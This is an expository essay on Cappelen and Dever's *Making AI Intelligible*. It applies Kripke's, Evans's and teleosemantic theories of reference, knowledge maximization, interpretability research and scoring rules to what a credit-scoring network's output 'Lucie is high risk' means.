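# Making AI Intelligible: Cappelen and Dever on how AI outputs can have meaning

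## Theories of reference before 2021 and the question of AI meaning

Machine-learning systems now score loan applicants, read medical scans and estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. People take the outputs as statements about the world, such as that an applicant is a poor risk or that a scan shows cancer. Whether the outputs have such meanings, and what could give them meaning, are questions for the philosophy of language. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) applies theories that earlier philosophers had built for human speech and thought to these questions. In outline, Cappelen and Dever answer that the meaning of an AI output depends on facts outside the system, such as its training and its use. They offer this answer as a first step and do not claim to have refuted sceptics about AI meaning.

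### Lucie's credit score

In the book's main example, a woman named Lucie applies to her bank for a mortgage. A neural network named SmartCredit takes in information about her and gives her a poor credit score of 550, and her application fails.

Lucie might first ask what the number 550 means. The bank can answer that it is a credit score, which measures how creditworthy she is. She might then ask what makes it mean that, since the network turns numbers into other numbers, and 550 could just as well be a weight in grams or a house number. Her third question is which meaningful considerations led to the score. Perhaps something in the network amounted to the consideration that she had missed payments, or perhaps nothing in it amounted to a consideration at all. An engineer could show her every step of the arithmetic without answering this question.

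Cappelen and Dever mainly pursue the second question. That is a good place to start, because explaining which considerations led to the score requires some account of what makes a network's state a consideration about anything.

Cappelen and Dever set aside whether an AI system is conscious. They also set aside the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for shuffling symbols, without understanding any Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Meaning and understanding do look separable, since a sentence in a book means something but understands nothing. This comparison does not settle much, however, because the sentence owes its meaning to people who understand it, and a sceptic may say that an AI output has meaning only in the same way.

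How SmartCredit produces a number like 550 matters for the rest of the argument. A neural network consists of many small units in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the answer to the next layer. The weights are more or less arbitrary at first, so the output has no bearing on anybody's credit. The programmers then use a labelled training set, here a large collection of past credit cases that human assessors have scored. They feed in a case and compare the network's output with the human score. If the network gives 710 where the assessor gave 550, the error is 160. Usually, an algorithm then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. After many such corrections, the outputs are close to the human scores.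 If the training has gone well, they are also close to the scores that assessors would have given to people outside the training set, such as Lucie.

No one writes down a rule for creditworthiness at any stage. The human scores affect the weights only through the errors, and the finished network contains the weights but not the scores. No weight is labeled "income" or "late payments", and the network may well reach the assessors' verdicts using patterns in the data that no assessor thought of. Someone who looks inside the finished network for the meaning of 550 will find many multiplications but no statement of what the number means.

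### Content and what fixes it

The *content* of an output, a sentence or a thought is what it says or is about, and its content allows it to be true or false. *Metasemantics* is the study of what gives words, thoughts or outputs their content. For example, "The name 'Aristotle' stands for Aristotle" states the content of a name, while metasemantics tries to explain why the name stands for him and not for Plato or for nobody. Lucie's second question is also a question in metasemantics.

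Internalists hold that what goes on inside the speaker or system fixes content, while externalists hold that content also depends partly on outside facts, such as history, surroundings and community. Hilary Putnam argued for externalism by imagining a distant planet where the lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. Two people who know no chemistry, one here and one there, could be alike in everything they think and feel and yet refer to different liquids by "water". Putnam concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head". Tyler Burge made a similar case about the community. He imagined a patient who falsely believes that he has arthritis, a disease of the joints, in his thigh. Had the same man, with the same inner history, grown up among people who used the word more loosely, he would have had a different belief, possibly a true one.

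### Kripke's chain of speakers

Saul Kripke had worked out a picture of this sort for proper names in lectures at Princeton in January 1970. His target was the description theory, which Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, breaks down into numbered theses. According to that theory, a speaker associates a name with a cluster of properties that he believes the bearer to have. The properties then take a kind of vote, in which some count for more than others, and the name refers to the one object that has most of them. If the vote produces no single winner, the name does not refer. Kripke describes the idea behind this as that of a speaker alone in a room, who could settle what he refers to even if the entire community of other speakers disappeared. (The theory is not internalist through and through, since it depends on the world which object fits the description.)

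Ignorance is a problem for the theory. A man in the street who hears the name Richard Feynman will say that Feynman is a physicist or something. Nothing he believes distinguishes Feynman from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist of the time, so his beliefs don't single out either man. But when he says "Feynman", he is still talking about Feynman.

Mistaken beliefs are a worse problem for the description theory. Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man named Schmidt did the work and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript. If the description theory were right, these people would be referring to Schmidt when they used Gödel's name, and what they said about the proof would be true. Kripke finds this plainly wrong, because they are saying something false about Gödel. There are similar cases in real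 life. Many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms for the natural numbers, which Kripke had heard were really Richard Dedekind's, but they still refer to Peano when they use his name.

Kripke argues that the description theory becomes circular if it switches to a safer description, such as "the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof". People can attribute the proof to Gödel only if they already refer to him, so if every speaker relied on this description, nobody would have picked out anyone in the first place.

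Kripke's own picture begins with an initial baptism, in which somebody names an object. The namer can usually point to the object but sometimes uses a description instead, as when Leverrier, in Kripke's telling, named Neptune from its effects on the orbits of other planets before anyone had seen it. (*Anchoring* is the general word for a first tie of this kind between an expression or output and a thing or property.) The name then passes from speaker to speaker, and each new speaker must intend to use it for whatever the previous one did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to his pet aardvark does not meet this condition. A speaker at the far end of the chain refers to the thing at its beginning, even if most of what he believes about it is false. He can also be wrong about the chain. If he learned "Cicero" from people who were talking about the Roman orator, but thinks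 he learned it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy, he still refers to the orator.

In his third lecture, Kripke extended his account of names to words for kinds, such as "gold" and "tiger". This brings the account closer to a predicate like "high risk", although high credit risk is hardly a natural kind in the way gold is.

Kripke insisted that he had given a better picture, not a theory. A causal chain may well run from "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, but children who use the name are probably not talking about him. A theory would need further conditions to rule such cases out, and Kripke did not supply them, partly because, as he told his audience, he was "sort of too lazy at the moment". He also pointed out that his account takes for granted the intention to keep the same reference, so it does not explain reference in terms of anything simpler. This assumption is modest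 for human speakers but harder to make for a machine, because it is far from obvious that a credit-scoring network intends anything.

### Evans and the dominant source

A name's reference can also change as it passes along a chain of speakers, without anyone intending it. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied it to the island, though he meant to use it just as his informants did. If the intention to preserve reference were enough, the name would still refer to the mainland. Evans (1973), in *The Causal Theory of Names*, concluded that Kripke had identified the wrong causal link. Evans argued that reference depends on how an object has shaped the information speakers now have, not on how its baptism led to their present use of the name.

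Philosophers now usually put this in terms of *mental files*. A mental file is a store of information that a person treats as being about one object. The file can be about that object even if the information is wrong, just as a blurred photograph is still of whoever stood in front of the camera. If the person has mixed up two people, the file will contain information from both. Evans proposes that the name refers to the file's *dominant source*, the object from which the most important information in the file derives. A few facts spread over a man's whole life can be more important than many details about one part of it, and importance also depends on why the speaker is interested in him.

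In Evans's best-known invented case, a young man nicknamed "Turnip" leaves his Highland village to seek his fortune. Some fifty years later a stranger settles as a hermit over the hill, and the few villagers old enough to remember Turnip wrongly think he has come back. They begin to use the name again, and younger villagers, who never knew the first man, pick it up from them. When an old villager says that Turnip is coming for his coffee, Evans holds, he says something false about the man who left, because that man is the source of most of what matters in the villager's file. The young villagers' information comes almost entirely from the hermit, so once the old villagers have died, "Turnip" can become the hermit's name, although no one decided to give it to him. If the old villagers had passed on enough rich and important stories about the first Turnip, he might have remained the dominant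 source for the young as well.

Evans thought both Kripke and the description theorists had missed an important distinction. The University of Washington's *Evans*, a teaching handout on his paper, describes it as the difference between what a speaker denotes by a name on a particular occasion and what has to hold for an expression to be the name of something at all. An old villager and a young one can use the same name to denote different men, but the word is the hermit's name only if the village has a shared practice of using it for him.

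One difficulty for the proposal is that dominance comes in degrees. Evans describes someone who gets to know a man slightly and then, without noticing the switch, gets to know his identical twin much better. The person's file is at first about the original man and eventually about the twin. In between, neither man dominates, and there is no fact about which of them the person is thinking of. Evans accepts this, and it seems a fair description of being confused about two people. Sainsbury (2025) raises a different difficulty. Evans thought it easy to become able to use a name for its bearer, but his wider work set much stricter requirements for thinking about that bearer. If learning to use a name is enough to let a person think about its bearer, the two views conflict, and Sainsbury argues that Evans's position needs major changes to become consistent.

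### Content from function

*Teleosemantics* is a family of theories that explain a state's content by the function it serves as a result of selection or design. In biology, the heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a thumping noise, because only the pumping helps explain why animals with hearts survived and reproduced. Inner states and signals can have functions in the same sense. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for safety. The habit has lasted because the slap sometimes came when there was danger, and on this view that is why it means danger. In David Papineau's version, which starts from human psychology, the content of a belief is roughly the condition under which the actions it prompts will satisfy the person's desires.

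The main attraction of the approach is that it explains how a signal can be false. A thing can fail to perform its function and still have that function, as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood. Likewise, a slap caused by a falling branch still means danger, even though it is a false alarm. If a signal simply meant whatever caused it, that slap would mean a falling branch, and no signal could ever be false.

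The beaver example comes from Ruth Millikan, who did more than almost anyone to develop teleosemantics. Cappelen and Dever list her among the founders of externalism, but their chapter on function discusses Papineau, cites Millikan only in a footnote and does not use her theory in detail.

The same chapter takes up an objection from Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps its tongue at small dark things that move past, which in a pond are nearly always flies. The state of the frog's visual system that sets off the snap could mean that there is a fly or that there is a small dark moving thing. Natural selection favoured frogs that caught what went by, but each successful snap in the frog's ancestry fits both descriptions, so the history of selection cannot settle which one the state means. This matters because a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake if the state means "fly", but not if it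 means "small dark moving thing". Fodor concludes that function leaves content indeterminate.

Millikan responds by looking at the parts of the animal that use the signal. A frog's stomach can do its work only if the tongue brings back food, so she argues that the signal means food. This makes the frog's response to the pellet a mistake. But it also implies that the signal from the frog's eye is about nutrition, and other defenders of teleosemantics, including Karen Neander, think it more plausible that the frog sees something small, dark and moving.

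## The 2021 argument that training and use fix what an output means

Theories of reference and function assume that there is some meaning to explain. In the second chapter of *Making AI Intelligible*, a fictional AI engineer called Alfred, talking with a philosopher, denies that this is true of neural networks. He grants that people in his trade say things like "the program says the mole is malignant", but he regards this as loose talk, like a driver saying that a car doesn't want to start.

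### Alfred and the perverse programmer

Suppose a network examines photographs of moles, and a screen displays "malignant" or "benign". Alfred at first holds that only the doctor says anything. On his view, the program produces a number, and the doctor, who has a mind and a language, tells the patient that she has cancer. But the doctor may have no other evidence about the mole. She calls it malignant because she takes the output to mean that, so it would be odd to treat her statement as the source of the output's meaning. There may also be no doctor, as when the result goes straight to the patient's phone.

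Alfred then suggests that the programmer is speaking through the program, since somebody had to choose the words on the screen. But the programmer has probably never heard of this patient and may be unable to tell one kind of mole from another. Cappelen and Dever add the case of a perverse programmer who relabels a working mole detector's output so that it displays a verdict of murder where it used to display one of malignant mole. If the programmer's choice fixed the meaning, the network's output would now be about whether people are murderers. That seems absurd, because the network still responds to moles exactly as it did before.

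The case is effective against the programmer, but what it shows about the output is less clear. The words on the screen are English, and a stranger would reasonably take them as an accusation. It may be better to separate the displayed sentence, which has its usual English meaning, from the network's state, which the relabelling hasn't changed. The case then supports the narrower conclusion that a programmer can't give that state a new content just by relabelling it.

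Finally, Alfred says that the program is only a tool, which people use to find things out as they use a hammer to drive in nails. But a map is also a tool, and it can still show the river in the wrong place. People use the mole detector by believing something because of its output, and nobody uses a hammer that way. Alfred could reply that a map has only *derived intentionality*, meaning that its content comes from the people who make and read it. This is a respectable position, but even if the detector's content is derived, someone still has to explain from whom and how. The case of the perverse programmer shows that the explanation can't simply appeal to what the maker decided.

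### Looking outside the system

The fourth chapter sets out the book's own theory in three claims. Cappelen and Dever hold that externalist theories should explain the content of AI outputs, that existing ones are too closely modelled on human beings, and that choosing how to make them less human-centred requires a higher-order principle.

Cappelen and Dever introduce the externalist claim by contrasting two kinds of program. A short program that tests for prime numbers might divide its input by 2, 3, 4 and so on, and output 1 if nothing divides it evenly and 0 otherwise. Someone without the manual could work out from the code that 1 means "prime". Nobody can work out what SmartCredit's 550 means by reading its code. If that output has a content, something other than a reading of the code must explain it.

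Cappelen and Dever compare the meaning of a network's output to the value of a banknote. A chemist could analyse the paper and ink completely without learning that the note is worth twenty pounds. Its value depends on the bank that issued it and the people who accept it, and it could become worthless without any change in the paper. Similarly, what an output means might depend on the people who trained the network, the cases they used and how others now use the output.

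The two programs probably differ less than they seem to. The prime-number program works on patterns of voltage, which stand for numbers only because engineers adopted a convention for reading them, so part of the explanation lies outside the program. This supports externalism, but it also means that the difficulty of reading a neural network is not what makes externalism true. A sceptic could equally conclude from that difficulty that the network has no content, and an internalist could conclude that its content is inside and hard to find. The argument makes an externalist explanation attractive without ruling out either alternative.

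### Removing the human details

None of the main externalist theories fits a machine without changes. Kripke's account relies on speakers' intentions, Evans's on their interests, and teleosemantics usually on natural selection. SmartCredit doesn't obviously have intentions, interests or a history of natural selection. Taken literally, the theories imply that its outputs refer to nothing.

Cappelen and Dever think this would confuse how human beings refer with what reference is. Someone who knew only human eyes might define seeing in terms of a single lens and a retina, and would then have to say that bees are blind. It would be better to ask what the lens and retina do, and look for anything else that does it. Cappelen and Dever call the corresponding method for theories of content *anthropocentric abstraction*. They take a feature of the human case, such as the intention to keep using a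 name for the same thing, and try to describe its role more generally. The human feature is then one thing that plays this role, and something in a machine's training or use may be another.

It is hard to know how far to abstract from the human case. If a theory required only that a thing had caused a state, every footprint would refer to a foot. If it kept too many human details, it would exclude machines by definition. Several abstractions lie between these extremes, and they can give different results for the same output. One might tie a credit score to the verdicts of the human assessors, and another to the repayments that the assessors were trying to predict. The original theories give no basis for choosing between these, since their authors had only human speakers in mind.

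### Whose knowledge counts

This is why Cappelen and Dever turn to *meta-metasemantics*, the study of why a particular metasemantic theory is the right one. They begin with an idea from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who revised the principle of charity associated with Donald Davidson. In its simplest form, the principle tells an interpreter to assign contents so that most of a speaker's beliefs are true. Williamson proposed that interpreters should maximize knowledge instead of truth.

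A case about three people shows the difference between maximizing true beliefs and maximizing knowledge. Alex is looking at Bea and forms many beliefs about her character on no good grounds. Nearly all of them are false of Bea but, by coincidence, true of Ceres, whom Alex has never met or heard of. Maximizing true beliefs would make Alex's beliefs about Ceres, which is plainly the wrong answer. Maximizing knowledge makes them about Bea, because Alex can't know anything about Ceres by luck but can see Bea and so knows at least a few things about her, such as where she is standing. The principle also suggests why causal theories of reference work as well as they do, since people usually come to know about things through causal contact with them.

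Williamson's version concerns the knowledge of the person being interpreted. Applied directly to SmartCredit, it would require contents that give SmartCredit as much knowledge as possible, but it is doubtful that a credit-scoring network knows anything. Cappelen and Dever therefore propose that the right theory of content for an AI system is the one that gives its interpreters the most knowledge. Banks and doctors consult these systems to learn about applicants and moles, so a good theory should assign the outputs contents that these users can learn from.

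Content can therefore vary with users' interests. A bank that wants to know who will repay a loan may learn most by taking a low score to mean that the applicant is a bad risk. A historian studying the prejudices of past assessors might learn more by taking the same score to mean that those assessors would have turned the applicant down. Cappelen and Dever accept this variation. It is tolerable, since externalists already let content depend on a community, and users are a community of a kind. But this makes it harder for Lucie to say that the bank has misread her score. If the bank's interests help fix what the score means, she needs another reason to say it means something else.

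A related worry is that interpreters could use the revised principle to excuse too many errors. Suppose an interpreter decides that the output "malignant" means only that the photograph resembles those that the trainers labelled malignant. On this reading, the output would be true more often, and the interpreter might seem to gain knowledge too easily. Cappelen and Dever have a partial defence. Their principle selects a general theory of content, so an interpreter can't adjust the meaning of each output to make it true. Also, a doctor who wants to know about cancer learns little from facts about resemblance. But this defence assumes that some knowledge is more valuable than other knowledge, and it is not obvious how to measure that.

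The need for guidance can recur one level up, because two parties might disagree about whether to maximize knowledge at all. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever later considered the case where the parties share no meta-metasemantics. They proposed going another level up, in a section titled "meta-meta-metasemantics to the rescue!"

### Evidence without content

The appeal to the interpreter's knowledge invites a simpler theory, on which a network's output is a reliable sign but has no content. A forester can learn that a tree is about thirty years old from the thirty rings in its trunk, without assigning the rings any content. Perhaps a doctor learns about a mole from a network's output in the same way. On this view, if the output misleads the doctor, only her belief is false, just as a forester may get a tree's age wrong because an odd season produced an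 extra ring.

The view makes few assumptions, and it explains why people are right to rely on these systems. In their last chapter, Cappelen and Dever argue against it using *adversarial images*, pictures altered slightly to fool a network. A few stickers can make a network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Changing the pixels of some other picture, too slightly for a person to notice, can make the network answer "stop sign". Most people would say that the network has made a mistake about stop signs. But if its output is only a sign of whatever it correlates with, it is unclear why the output should be a sign of stop signs in particular. It correlates even more closely with some complicated pattern of pixels that real stop signs and the altered pictures share, and if the output is a sign of that pattern, the network has made no mistake.

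A defender of the evidence view could reply that the network has a purpose, as a smoke alarm does. When burnt toast sets off the alarm, we can call that a false alarm without supposing that the alarm has a language. This seems right, but it concedes much of the dispute, because an output has something very like a content once a purpose determines when it is correct.

The same pictures are also a problem for Cappelen and Dever. If the network responds to an obscure pattern of pixels, its output may always have been about that pattern rather than stop signs. This is Fodor's problem of the frog and the fly again, since every photograph of a stop sign in the training set may also have contained the pattern.

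They have stronger grounds than the frog's defenders. The people who labelled the photographs were sorting them by whether they showed stop signs and did not know about the pattern. Anyone using the network to drive a car also learns far more from an output about stop signs than from one about a pattern nobody can describe. These are good reasons to interpret the output as being about stop signs when people supply the labels and use the results. They are weaker when a system finds its own categories in unlabelled data, because nobody has sorted the examples.

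### Explainable AI and the inside of the network

The field of explainable AI tries to answer questions like Lucie's about which considerations led to a score, often by examining what happens inside a system. In their fourth chapter, Cappelen and Dever say only that a system's internal structure is not the sole source of its content. In their closing pages, they go further and suggest that the internal workings are irrelevant to the kind of explanation people want. They point out that people explain their decisions to one another all the time without using neuroscience.

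The observation is correct, but it shows only that some explanations don't require knowing what happens inside a person or system. That knowledge can still be relevant. A man can explain why he sold his house without mentioning his brain, but if a tumour has changed his judgement, a scan may explain the sale better than anything he says. The comparison also ignores that people can usually state their reasons when asked, while SmartCredit outputs only the number 550.

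Language models can at least offer reasons in words. The philosopher Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the reasoning they write out is often unfaithful to the processes that produced the answer and probably leaves much out. A user who wants to know whether the stated reason was the real one needs other evidence, and the inside of the model is an obvious place to look for it.

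Researchers have had some success there. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic. Single units in such a network tend to take part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a more readable replacement for parts of it. The replacement has 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers labelled features by looking at the text that activates them. When they gave the model a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin". In the replacement, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer.

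To check that the original model also worked this way, the researchers suppressed its Texas features and put in California features, which they had found using a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is fairly direct evidence that an intermediate step about Texas helped produce the first answer, although the researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating alongside it. The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are among its successes.

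Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, listed 171 words for emotions and had a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 1,200 short stories for each. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions, which gave a direction in the model's activity, or "vector", for that emotion. The vectors depended on more than emotional words. When a user reported feeling great after taking a painkiller, the "terrified" vector was more active if the dose was 8,000 milligrams than if it was 1,000, though the rest of the message was the same.

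The researchers also tested whether the vectors affected what the model did. They asked it to choose between pairs of 64 activities and turned its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. For half of the activities, they added a vector while the model read about them. The "blissful" vector raised these activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, the size of this effect correlated strongly (0.85) with how well each vector's ordinary activity had predicted the model's preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues add that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

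Both studies make it hard to maintain that a network's internals are irrelevant to explaining its outputs. An externalist can reply that the researchers' labels come from outside the network. A feature counts as a Texas feature because text about Texas activates it, and the emotion vectors come from stories that were already about those emotions. Chalmers describes two principles that most theories of mental content draw on, and both apply here. On the first, a state represents what it carries information about, which researchers discover by seeing what activates it. On the second, a state represents whatever the processing and behaviour it drives are directed at, which researchers discover by changing the state, as with Texas and California. The first principle is externalist in spirit because it ties what a state represents to what causes it.

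The reply is good as far as content goes. Other writers have read the emotion findings similarly. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes the vectors as structures that track how human language expresses emotion. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) warns that a model might inherit the relations between fear, anger and joy from human text without having emotions of its own. It also points out that interventions don't settle the matter, because a feature that only helps predict text about fear would still affect what the model writes.

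Externalism makes it harder to work out what a network represents by looking inside it. If people elsewhere had used the word "Texas" in all the same sentences, but for a different place, a model trained on their writing could have had exactly the same features, and an externalist would say that those features were about the other place. Chalmers offers three ways around this objection. Interpreters can study the environment as well as the network. They can restrict themselves to "narrow" content, which depends only on the system's internal state. Or they can use facts about the environment where these are available and otherwise settle for a description, such as "the clear liquid around here" for water. The first option is compatible with what Cappelen and Dever say in their fourth chapter.

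No one can learn from the outside facts alone which state was active when SmartCredit produced Lucie's score, or what that state did. The training data and the bank's purposes might make some state of SmartCredit about missed payments, but the network could contain that state and still have rejected her because of her postcode. Finding out requires looking inside the network. Chalmers argues that explanations need whole propositions and the system's attitudes to them, as well as concepts, so even an active feature for missed payments would be only part of an answer. In his lending example, a system that believes banks often deny loans to some group is very different from one whose goal is to deny that group loans, though the same concepts may be active in both.

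## The 2021 case study of the output "Lucie is high risk"

Chapters 5 to 7 of *Making AI Intelligible* apply anthropocentric abstraction, which removes human details from theories of content, to a single output. When SmartCredit gives Lucie a poor score, the bank takes it to mean that Lucie is high risk. Cappelen and Dever ask what connects "high risk" to a property of borrowers, what makes the output about Lucie, and how the two combine into something true or false.

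### "High risk"

On Kripke's account, a word for a kind gets its reference through a baptism, in which somebody applies the word to a sample and intends it for whatever kind the sample belongs to. SmartCredit has no such intentions, so Cappelen and Dever propose that training takes the place of the baptism. The corrections made during training cause the output to depend more and more on whatever distinguishes the cases that people labelled high risk. Copies of the finished network at other branches of the bank would be a reasonable counterpart to Kripke's chain of later speakers.

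But labels can be wrong. Suppose the assessors mistakenly marked three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. The property of being high risk then fits all but three of the labels, while being either high risk or one of A, B and C fits them all. Something has to explain why the output means the simpler property. The difficulty resembles Fodor's problem of the frog and the fly, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) discusses it under Fodor's name for it, the *disjunction problem*. Kripke's reply for his own examples was that a sample of gold might include a few pieces of something else, since the word "gold" refers to the kind that almost all the pieces belong to.

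*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses a small two-layer network that learns from artificial data in which some labels, chosen at random, are wrong. At first the network learns the pattern that the correct labels share, and it puts the mislabelled cases in their true class. Later it memorizes some of the wrong labels and gets worse at new cases. If SmartCredit behaved like this and the bank stopped training early, it would rate A, B and C as safe. After longer training, it might rate them as high risk. Lucie isn't one of the three, so it would be strange if the meaning of her score depended on when the bank stopped training.

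Real assessors' mistakes are often less random than this. If the assessors had marked down everyone from one district, the network could have learned about the district as easily as it learned about missed payments. The case for reading the output as "high risk or from that district" would then be much stronger.

Cappelen and Dever also consider invented training cases. Training on invented borrowers involves no causal contact with a high-risk person. Yet a network trained entirely on such cases might be just as accurate as one trained on real records, and it would be odd to say that only the second was about risk. A pilot can learn what a stall is in a simulator because the people who built it knew about real stalls. Similarly, the network would be causally connected to real borrowers through whoever invented the cases. This explanation works less well if that person had mistaken ideas about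 credit, since the network might then be about those ideas and not about credit risk.

### The choice of score

How a bank measures errors during training may also affect what the output means. Suppose an applicant really is high risk, but the network gives this a probability of only 0.01. The *Brier score* adds the squared gaps between probability and truth for both outcomes, high risk and not high risk, which gives a penalty of 1.9602. Lowering the probability to 0.001 raises the penalty to 1.996002, an increase of less than 2 per cent. The *log score* is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true outcome. In base 10, it rises from 2 to 3, an increase of 50 per cent.

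(The Brier formula that Cappelen and Dever print counts only one class, and would give 0.9801 and 0.998001. Their figures also count the squared gap for "not high risk", which doubles both penalties and leaves the percentage unchanged.)

They suggest that the log score suits cases where very bad errors matter most. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, explain why in terms of decisions. Lenders differ over how bad it is to refuse a good borrower compared with accepting a bad one. The Brier score averages a network's losses over all these views equally, while the log score gives more weight to extreme views, on which one error is far worse than the other.

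More surprisingly, Cappelen and Dever suggest that, depending on the score, the output might come to mean "high risk" or instead "bitcoin speculator or high-risk non-speculator". The second description fits every speculator, including the safe ones.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose ten applicants speculate in bitcoin, and eight of them are high risk while two are safe. Training could produce either of two networks, which give the same outputs for all other applicants. The discerning network gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 for nine of the speculators, but gives the tenth, who is high risk, only a 0.001 probability of being high risk. The sweeping network gives all ten a 0.9 probability of being high risk.

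| | Total Brier penalty | Total log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Discerning network | 2.00 | 3.04 |
| Sweeping network | 3.40 | 2.37 |

The discerning network does better on the Brier score, but the sweeping one does better on the log score because the discerning network's single error is so confident. A bank that used the log score would get a network that flags every speculator.

Cappelen and Dever rely on knowledge maximization to decide what such an output means, so the correct reading is the one that would give the bank the most knowledge. If the bank reads the sweeping network's flags as "high risk", it will be right about eight of the ten speculators. If it reads them as "bitcoin speculator or high-risk non-speculator", it will be right about all ten, but it will learn nothing about whether any of them will repay. So the principle favours "high risk" only if useful knowledge counts for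 more than a larger number of correct beliefs. The choice of reading also determines whether the network's output about the two safe speculators is false, or true but misunderstood by the bank.

### Both scores have the same target

The example depends on an assumption about the network. Let *q* be the true probability that a case has the label "high risk", given the information the network receives, and let *p* be the probability the network gives. The expected Brier penalty is

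2*q*(1 − *p*)² + 2(1 − *q*)*p*² = 2(*p* − *q*)² + 2*q*(1 − *q*).

The network can't change the last term, and the squared term is smallest when *p* = *q*. The expected log penalty is

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*).

With natural logarithms, its slope is (*p* − *q*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when *p* is above *q*. The penalty is therefore lowest at *p* = *q* again, and changing to base 10 only rescales it. Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives the Brier and log scores as its first two examples.

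With enough data and a flexible enough network, then, successful training should lead to the same answers under either score. If the data distinguish the safe speculators from the others, a network that tells them apart will score better than both networks in the table. If the data don't, both scores are best when the network gives all ten a probability of 0.8.

Different proper scores can still rank networks differently when the networks fall short of this. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that this can happen with imperfect forecasters even with unlimited data. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, similarly notes that if no setting of a model matches the source of the data, fitting it with different proper scores leads to different settings, and collecting more data generally doesn't fix the mismatch. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*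 (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. Log loss did best on a measure of decision quality when the model could match the data, but a loss designed for decisions did better when the model could not. The experiment used only two artificial data sources and linear models, which are much less flexible than neural networks.

*Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (2020) compared neural networks trained with the Brier score (square loss) and with log loss (cross-entropy). The networks trained with the Brier score were at least as accurate in 22 of 28 tasks. Changing the score therefore doesn't have to make a network less accurate, although two equally accurate networks can be wrong about different people.

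Lenders' statisticians use both scores. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) uses the Brier score and log loss, along with a version of log loss that gives each default more weight, roughly in inverse proportion to the default rate. Unlike the choice between the two plain scores, this weighting changes which output minimizes the penalty. If 2 per cent of borrowers default, each default counts about fifty times, and a network that minimized the weighted penalty perfectly would give a borrower with a 2 per cent risk a score of about 0.5. Anyone who knew the weight could convert that score back into a probability, so the weighting alone is not a good reason to conclude that the score is no longer about default.

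The shared target weakens the bitcoin example, but it also suggests a better answer than counting what the bank learns. Perhaps an output's meaning depends on what training pushes the network towards, even if the network doesn't get there. Both scores push towards the same probabilities, so the output would mean "high risk" under either, and the sweeping network would be wrong about the two safe speculators. But *q* is the probability of a label, so if the assessors marked down a whole district, both scores would push the network to do the same.

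### "Lucie"

SmartCredit uses figures for income, debts and payments, and doesn't need a name. Cappelen and Dever take seriously the worry that its output may therefore mean only that something satisfying C is high risk, where C is a list of the properties in the application. If so, the output could be true because of a stranger whose figures happened to match Lucie's. And if a clerk mistyped Lucie's income, she would no longer satisfy C, so the output wouldn't be about her. Kripke raised the same problems for the view that names refer by means of descriptions.

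*Making AI Intelligible* bases its answer on Evans's idea of a dominant source, the object from which the most important information in a file comes. SmartCredit may have no mind to keep a file in, but the data it receives about an applicant can serve as a file of sorts. Most of that data comes from Lucie, including the record of her missed payments. If she is the dominant source, the output is about her even when some of the figures are wrong.

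It is less clear what should count as important in such a file. Suppose the name and address are Lucie's, but the payment history belongs to another customer with the same name. If importance depends on how much the information affects the score, the other customer may be the dominant source, in which case the output is about her and is correct. If it depends on what the bank wants to know, the output is about Lucie and is probably false. The second answer seems better because the bank is deciding on Lucie's application, but it again makes the content depend on the users.

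A dominant source can also change without anybody noticing. Cappelen and Dever describe a system that forecasts the US economy, but California gradually becomes the main source of its information. On the dominant-source account, its forecasts are eventually about California, so a forecast of strong growth could be true even if the national economy was shrinking.

This resembles Evans's story of the villagers who gradually came to use an absent man's nickname for a hermit, but the verdict is harder to accept. The younger villagers knew the hermit and wanted to talk about him, whereas people who consult the forecaster may still want to know about the whole country. If a pollster interviews only Californians about a national election, he has a bad national poll, and few people would say that he has unknowingly produced a good poll about California. What the forecasts are about probably depends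 on how people use them. If people use them to plan national spending, it seems more natural to say that the forecasts are about the United States and have become unreliable.

### Saying something about her

An output could stand for Lucie and for high risk without meaning that she is high risk. For example, a form with her name at the top and "high risk" beside an empty box mentions both but contains no claim about her. The form lacks *predication*, which means applying a property to an object.

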